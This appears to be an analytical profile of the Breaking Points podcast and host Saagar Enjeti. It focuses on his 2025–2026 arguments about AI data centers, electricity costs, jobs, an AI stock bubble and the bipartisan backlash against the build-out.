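Grim, then a reporter at the left-leaning site The Intercept, and Emily Jashinsky, an editor at the conservative Federalist, helped fill the vacancy at Rising in 2021 and followed Ball and Enjeti to Breaking Points in September 2022. The Daily Beast reported that they could still appear on Rising as guests on any day but Friday, which they were reserving for the new show. Their programme, Counter Points, later settled on Wednesdays, and they also stood in when Ball or Enjeti was away. By 2026 the Wednesday show had dropped that name. Ball and Enjeti usually host on Mondays, Tuesdays and Thursdays. On Fridays the hosts talk more informally from home, and a producer, Griffin Davis, has moderated since 2025.

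The YouTube channel had more than 830,000 subscribers when Grim and Jashinsky joined, according to Mediaite's *Two Hosts Bolt From The Hill's 'Rising' for 'Breaking Points' Podcast*. It reached one million in June 2023 and 1.21 million by the move to Locals. On 24 February 2026 it had 1.73 million subscribers and 1.05 billion views, and by 1 June it had 2.05 million subscribers and 1.2 billion views. The channel averaged about 1.7 million views a day between those dates, up from roughly 600,000 a day before then. The United States went to war with Iran four days into that period, which probably explains part of the increase.

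In 2024 Enjeti made a larger claim, telling Hoffman that CNN probably drew a third as many people on an average evening as Breaking Points did. CNN averaged a little under 600,000 prime-time viewers in 2023, so his show would have needed about 1.7 million people a day. The show's YouTube channel got far fewer views than that on a typical day, and one person can account for several views. CNN's figure is also an average for any given minute, so its total audience over an evening is larger. Unless the podcast had around a million daily listeners, he was exaggerating.

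He was more convincing about costs. He estimated that his show cost 99 percent less to make than a network's. He also explained that the networks did not need to change because cable companies pay them a fee for each household that receives the channel, whether or not anyone there watches it. He thought these fees would keep them profitable for about seven more years.

In March 2026 Breaking Points won Best Political Podcast at the iHeartPodcast Awards. iHeart also distributes the show, according to Podnews' *Breaking Points with Krystal and Saagar*, so it has a commercial interest in the winner. The charts are better evidence of the show's standing. That month it ranked 16th on YouTube's American podcast chart but only 72nd on Spotify's, which suggests that its strength is in video.

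### Balance and trust

Enjeti told Hoffman that he hadn't given much thought to the left-right format when he started. Viewers later told him it was one of the main things they liked. They had always sensed that news presenters had hidden biases, whereas he and Ball were open about theirs, and each could supply the argument the other left out.

This depends on both of them continuing to do it. One Apple Podcasts reviewer complained that the show had begun to feel "like millennial CNN", with Ball dominating the conversation and Enjeti, once a counterweight, now seeming to "check out". In January 2026, a user on the show's Locals page accused Ball and Grim of ignoring a video about immigration enforcement in Minneapolis because it didn't suit their narrative. Two complaints can't establish that a show with about two million followers has moved left, but they are the opposite of Robinson's fear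 in 2020 that Rising would teach the left to tolerate nationalists.

After the November 2024 election, David Sirota, who founded the investigative news site The Lever and wrote speeches for Sanders's 2020 campaign, came on the show to discuss the Democrats' defeat with Ball and Enjeti. Within about a week, Breaking Points was offering its supporters half-price Lever subscriptions and calling the site one of its "key partners". The promotion was open, and many viewers would share the site's interest in corruption. But a viewer deciding how much weight to give Sirota's analysis would want to know about the partnership, much as a viewer of the Giuliani interview needed to know about the sponsor.

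In 2021, Axios raised a wider concern that Breaking Points and similar ventures could lead audiences to distrust everything in the news, because their hosts make a living partly by attacking the press. Ball and Enjeti sometimes used phrases such as the "fake news New York Times". Enjeti's answer, in effect, is that the establishment earned the distrust.

### War and the establishment

Enjeti told Hoffman that he was in politics "for one reason", the Iraq war. He grew up in the Texas town that houses George H.W. Bush's presidential library, surrounded by people who supported the invasion. It still angered him that the war's architects had kept their standing. He recalled seeing Paul Wolfowitz, the former deputy defence secretary who had pressed for the war, strolling through Washington on his way to get coffee. He thought Trump's attack on Jeb Bush over Iraq during the 2016 Republican primary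 campaign was one of the most powerful moments in modern American politics.

The same distrust led Enjeti to what he calls his biggest mistake, which was not believing American intelligence agencies when they warned in early 2022 that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. He has since accepted responsibility, blamed his anti-establishment bias and said he is now more careful with predictions. But he also said he wouldn't take criticism for it from anyone who had advocated the Iraq war and never apologised. Those critics' record on Iraq has no bearing on whether he was right about Ukraine, though it is easy to see why they annoy him.

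He argued in the same conversation that business has accountability that government lacks, because a bad idea costs the owner money. His own experience doesn't fit this very well. Between July 2021 and September 2022, a period that includes the invasion, the channel grew from nearly half a million subscribers to more than 830,000, so he gained many more viewers than he may have lost over the mistake.

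His views on education follow from the realignment thesis, in which a college degree is the main dividing line in politics. He thinks too many young Americans pursue a degree, and wants it to be culturally acceptable for a good share of them to do something else. He opposed cancelling student debt without changing how students borrow, because total debt would return to its previous level in about five years. He also said that the extra pay graduates earn was disappearing except in a few subjects. That is an exaggeration, since graduates still earn much more on average, though the gain varies a lot by subject.

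Enjeti reads a lot of history and likes to argue from it. He compared the present to the late nineteenth century, when mutual hatred between the parties produced very high turnout, and noted that the 2020 election was also bitter and had unusually high turnout. The comparison is a good one, although he misdated the anti-immigrant Know Nothing party, which belongs to the 1850s. His favourite presidents are those who remade a failing system. He called Franklin Roosevelt "a king", at least partly as praise.

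In January 2026, after Trump attacked Venezuela, Grim and Jashinsky interviewed the writer Christian Parenti under a title that asked whether the attack had blown up "the horseshoe", the supposed meeting of the far left and far right. On Saturday 28 February, Ball and Enjeti recorded an extra 44-minute episode on the attack on Iran, which they called a "regime change" war in the title. Enjeti had objected to the idea almost two years earlier, telling Hoffman, "Now they want to bomb Iran. It never ends." He had sounded more hawkish about Iran in 2020, after the killing of Soleimani. These positions don't strictly conflict, because a person can favour killing a general and still oppose a war to replace his government. But by 2026, Enjeti's stated opposition to war with Iran put him at odds with Trump.

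## Artificial intelligence as a political issue, 2025–2026

When the Iran war began, Enjeti had already been warning for four months that voters would turn against another of Trump's commitments, the build-out of artificial intelligence. He made the case to an industry audience on 24 October 2025 on TBPN, a live weekday technology talk show hosted by John Coogan and Jordi Hays. Before the appearance, he had been texting Coogan about AI almost every morning.

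### Power bills, jobs and control

Enjeti started with the electricity used by data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They compete with their neighbours for power on an aging grid. Enjeti said they used 40 percent of the electricity in Virginia, where he lives, and about a third in Oregon. He granted that much of this power served ordinary cloud computing and the federal government. He added that people in China didn't worry about data centers because they considered electricity a solved problem.

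He also cited misleading headlines about power bills rising by 267 percent near data centers. The figure came from a Bloomberg News analysis and was the five-year increase in wholesale electricity prices in the worst-affected places. Household bills rose far less because wholesale power is only one part of them.

Hays asked why data centers couldn't pay a higher rate than everyone else. Enjeti liked the idea but said the American power system didn't work that way, apart from some legislation under discussion in Oregon and a few other states. But regulators routinely set different rates for homes, shops and factories, and Oregon had passed its data center law earlier that year. The fight over electricity bills is therefore partly about how regulators divide the costs, and it is easier to settle than he suggested.

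Hays then remarked that data centers were enormous projects with almost no job creation, and Enjeti agreed. Construction employs electricians and plumbers for a while, but a finished data center needs few people. He saw this as following 25 years of technology companies hollowing out towns. As an example, he said Amazon had told a shareholder meeting that it wanted to employ 600,000 fewer people. The figure actually came from a New York Times report that week on internal Amazon documents about using robots to avoid hiring that many workers by 2033.

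The following month he appeared on Bloomberg's economics podcast Odd Lots, in the episode *The Politics of AI Are About to Explode* (2025). There he put more emphasis on technology executives, who he argued were confirming an existing fear by repeatedly telling people that AI would replace them. The public also felt, he said, that it had no control over a technology run by a handful of chief executives, some of whom had already lost its trust over social media. AI gave Enjeti a new argument for restraining dominant companies, which he had supported since at least 2020.

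Enjeti expected these grievances to bring the left and right together. Bernie Sanders had called for breaking up OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, just before Enjeti went on TBPN. Enjeti thought the socialist left and much of the right would both decide they had had "enough", the right mainly because it distrusted the men in charge. He asked why anyone would want to give so much power to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was "introducing AI porn". Altman had said that month that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. On Odd Lots, Enjeti cited Matt Walsh, a conservative commentator, and his own colleague Ryan Grim as examples of the convergence.

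### Railroads and the vice president

On Odd Lots, Enjeti drew a parallel with the farmers' revolt against the railroads in the 1880s and 1890s. Farmers had welcomed the railroads, which carried their grain to distant markets. Many then found that only one line served their town and that it could charge them almost any price. Congress began to regulate the railroads in 1887, and in 1892 the People's Party, the original Populists, called for the government to own them. Enjeti's point was that early enthusiasm won't protect an industry once people think it does them more harm than good.

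The comparison works well for the politics and less well for the economics. A farmer couldn't sell his crop without the railroad, but residents of a town that refuses a data center can still use ChatGPT. The Populists also wanted cheaper railroads, and most wanted more of them. The closest modern equivalent of the railroad may be the electric utility, because households usually can't switch and have to pay what it charges.

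Enjeti thought AI put J.D. Vance in an awkward position. The technology investor Peter Thiel had spent about $15 million supporting Vance's 2022 Senate campaign, and Vance had to keep the goodwill of men like Thiel, Elon Musk and Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir. But a growing number of right-wing commentators regarded AI as demonic. Trump had made Vance's position harder by siding with technology leaders on H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers, which angered activists who wanted less immigration. Populists on the left had no such donors to consider and were already opposing data centers.

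Enjeti didn't predict which way Vance would go. On TBPN he had said only that he was curious to see where Vance landed.

### A bubble and a better Microsoft Teams

Enjeti made two economic claims that October, separate from his political argument. One was that AI shares looked like technology shares at the peak of the dot-com boom. Just before going on air, he had used ChatGPT to compare the two periods and concluded that the rise in technology stocks almost exactly matched that of 1999.

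Enjeti worried most about vendor financing, in which a supplier funds its own customers. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, had said in September that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a major buyer of those chips. Cisco had lent money to buyers of its network equipment in the 1990s, and many of them couldn't repay it when the boom ended. Enjeti feared that Americans' retirement savings and the growth of the whole economy had come to depend on one sector, though he didn't predict that OpenAI would go bankrupt.

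Enjeti also claimed that AI products were only slightly better internet services. "AGI is not coming, guys. What's coming is porn," he said, referring to artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most intellectual work. He had tried OpenAI's new web browser and found it "fine". A man he knew at the consulting firm Accenture used AI to summarise meetings. Enjeti said a "little bit better Microsoft Teams" was not the vision that AI companies such as Anthropic were selling.

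Coogan suggested that AI might resemble the credit card, which never had a dramatic moment but made millions of purchases slightly easier. Enjeti agreed completely and said this was why the grand rhetoric bothered him so much.

If AI was just a better version of Teams, it was unlikely to put masses of people out of work. Enjeti's political forecast could still be right, because it only required voters to believe the executives who said it would. But he was predicting a revolt over job losses when he had little reason to expect the losses himself.

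### "In fact, I do believe you"

Enjeti returned to TBPN on 9 April 2026, after OpenAI had bought the show. He joked that he was testing its editorial independence by suggesting that the country might need a "Butlerian jihad", the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

Enjeti had changed his mind about how powerful AI was. That week Anthropic had held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release and offered it first to companies that could use it to fix weaknesses in important software. Enjeti told the industry to stop talking about scary things "because I'm starting to believe you. In fact, I do believe you." He was persuaded partly because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seemed sincere. Sincerity is weak evidence about a technology, and Enjeti, a self-described Luddite, said he didn't know a great deal about it. The restricted release was a better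 reason to believe the company, because it was holding back a model it could have sold.

Enjeti also thought Congress should turn into law the "ratepayer protection pledge" that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had signed at the White House. The companies had promised to pay for their data centers' power and grid connections. Latitude Media, which covers the energy business, asked whether the pledge was political theatre. Enjeti wanted developers to have to prove to the city council, the state and the federal government that they could supply the power they needed. He said even that would not be enough, because local distrust had grown so deep, and called for "genuine democratic buy in".

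Hays answered that data centers provided 31 percent of local tax revenue in some parts of Virginia. Enjeti replied that voters didn't feel the benefit, and that Amazon had already let them down over its second headquarters in Northern Virginia. By July he was saying that the headquarters was "just not happening", which was an exaggeration. Amazon had opened the first part in 2023 with about 8,000 employees, though it had postponed the rest and was far short of the 25,000 jobs it had promised. Enjeti's account of the 2025 race for governor also changed. In October he said both candidates wanted to "do something" about data centers, but by April he remembered both as opposing them. The winner, Abigail Spanberger, had campaigned on making data centers pay their share, which is closer to his first account.

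Coogan asked whether anyone could support a data center that had its own clean power and did no environmental harm. "Absolutely," said Enjeti, who favors nuclear power. With enough electricity, he argued, nobody would care what got built. A few minutes later he said the anger was no longer just about electricity, and that people felt they had lost control over their jobs and their country. These explanations conflict, because if the second is right, a town with cheap power will still object. The second also fits better with his demand for local consent.

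He took that view further on TBPN's 15 July 2026 episode, *Stripe x PayPal, Codex Micro, Saagar Enjeti Joins*. Trump had just praised data centers as "money machines" and attacked New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, for blocking them. Enjeti said he had always known how much the technology companies needed Trump, but he was surprised by how much Trump now needed them. He said their spending was holding up the stock market while tariffs and the price of oil weighed on it. He had discussed a milder version of this on Odd Lots, as a reason to expect little antitrust action from the administration.

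Trump had also appealed to the race with China. Hays thought most people would rather lose that race than lose their jobs, and Enjeti agreed. The hosts argued that AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed, and that companies were blaming ordinary layoffs on AI. Enjeti said this made no difference to someone who had just been laid off. By then executives had stopped predicting mass unemployment, but he thought the public's belief in it was "rock solid".

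His view of AI's usefulness had changed much less. Two products had amazed him in the past 20 years, the iPhone 4 and Tesla's self-driving software, which had just taken him through a 12-hour road trip. He thought AI still lacked a moment like that. He had accepted the industry's warnings faster than its promises. This is compatible with what he said in April, since a model can be dangerous in the hands of a hacker and still do little for a commentator.

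### The case against him

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, made the main economic argument for the build-out. According to Hays in October 2025, Sacks held that the American economy would hardly be growing without AI. Enjeti accepted the claim and said an AI adviser ought to be making it, but he thought it was a terrible thing for a national leader to tell voters. He agreed when Hays summarized the message as growing the economy "so you can lose your job".

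He may have conceded too much, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips in data centers, and money spent on imports adds nothing to American output.

Sacks and Enjeti also differ over who should oversee the technology. In All-In's *Can the AI Industry Regulate Itself?* (2026), Sacks discussed a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry standards body like the one that regulates American stockbrokers, and set out five conditions for making it work. Such a body might be better than a town council at testing models, but it would not give residents the say over local projects that Enjeti was asking for.

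The day after his April interview, the libertarian magazine Reason (2026) quoted him on the "rising populist tide", called the opposition to data centers "mostly incoherent", and pointed to the centers' economic benefits. Tran (2026), in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*, judged some local concerns real and others overstated. Faster, Please!'s *Data center distortions*, an interview with the energy analyst Shuting Pomerleau, raised the possibility that data centers were exposing problems the grid had had for years. Enjeti would agree with much of that, since he blames the aging grid too. A large new customer can lower other people's bills by sharing the fixed costs of a network with spare capacity, but it raises them when the utility has to build new plants and lines and charges everyone for them.

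Jordan Schneider, who hosts the podcast ChinaTalk, appeared on TBPN after Enjeti in October 2025 and doubted that the backlash would matter much. He said a few places might protest loudly enough to keep data centers out, but America is big, and a data center is nearly as useful in a remote area as in Virginia. He and Enjeti could both be right, because Schneider was talking about whether companies could still build and Enjeti about whether politicians would suffer politically for it.

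### The backlash arrives

Enjeti had told TBPN that the issue would "go national in 2026", and it did. Roberts, in *Making sense of the data center backlash*, counted more than 120 moratoriums in 38 states, holding up $130 billion in projects. In a poll cited in a public television report on KQED, seven in ten Americans said they would oppose a data center in their own community.

The convergence he expected was also visible. Brookings described lawmakers from both parties warning about the power of a few AI companies, and Reason named Sanders and Josh Hawley as leading critics of data centers. But he had also expected Tucker Carlson to lead the movement on the right, with politicians such as Hawley and Marjorie Taylor Greene following, and it did not spread that way. Greene left Congress in January 2026, and by April Enjeti himself was calling the backlash a "bottom up phenomenon". Residents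 of Port Washington, Wisconsin, had just won a referendum requiring voters' approval before the city could give large developments a certain kind of tax subsidy. Enjeti overstated the measure by describing it as effectively a ban on new projects.

He had also said that Democrats would win "a decent amount of elections", and they won the November midterms. This was the safest of his forecasts, because the president's party nearly always loses ground in midterms, and in 2026 voters also had a war and high oil prices to be angry about. The clearest case of a data center deciding a race was a Democratic primary in Edgecombe County, North Carolina. When the county commissioners approved a data center near his home, a Vietnam veteran named David Batts told them "We will primary you". In March he unseated a four-term commissioner, according to OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026).

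None of this stopped the build-out, so Schneider has so far been right about construction. In May, Fortune (2026) put the value of blocked projects at 8 to 20 percent of the largest cloud companies' annual spending, and reported that the rating agency Moody's considered the chip shortage a more pressing constraint. A month later, Fortune (2026) also listed regulation and the state of the grid as causes of delay.

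Developers may also be able to pay for consent. In July, Hays proposed that they give residents about $500 a month, which Enjeti called "a very good idea". Roberts and his guests made a similar case for batteries, solar roofs and money for schools, which would cost very little compared with the projects. If such offers work, people's objections are more about who benefits than about AI.

### Shares, software and entry-level jobs

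The market forecast has been less accurate so far. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, but not on the scale of the crash after 2000, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost more than three quarters of its value. Enjeti gave no date for a crash, so he may still prove right.

His worry about suppliers funding their own customers is harder to dismiss. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in his April 2026 letter to shareholders that AI revenue at the company's cloud business was running at more than $15 billion a year and that it couldn't meet all the demand. TBPN discussed the letter on the day Enjeti returned to the show. But Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, which buys computing from it, so some of that revenue comes from a customer Amazon helped fund.

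Enjeti's claim that AI was only a slightly better internet is wrong about what the technology can do. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which is why Anthropic held it back. What most people get out of AI is harder to judge. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by then, according to Jassy's letter, so a great many people had found some use for it. But Hays had pointed out in October that people also keep using social media they say they hate. Heavy use doesn't prove that AI has improved people's lives, which is what Enjeti had asked the industry to show him.

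The mass unemployment that executives used to predict has not arrived. Altman said in July 2026 that AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed, which he hadn't expected, though he has an interest in saying so. Kathryn Anne Edwards, a labor economist interviewed in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, doubts that AI will create a class of permanently idle Americans, but she still wants the government to repair the safety net. The evidence is more worrying for people starting out. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Other changes in hiring could explain some of that decline, but it fits a passing remark Enjeti made in October 2025. While making fun of automatic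 meeting summaries, he said they meant a company didn't have to hire "some entry level guy", "although maybe that's not great".
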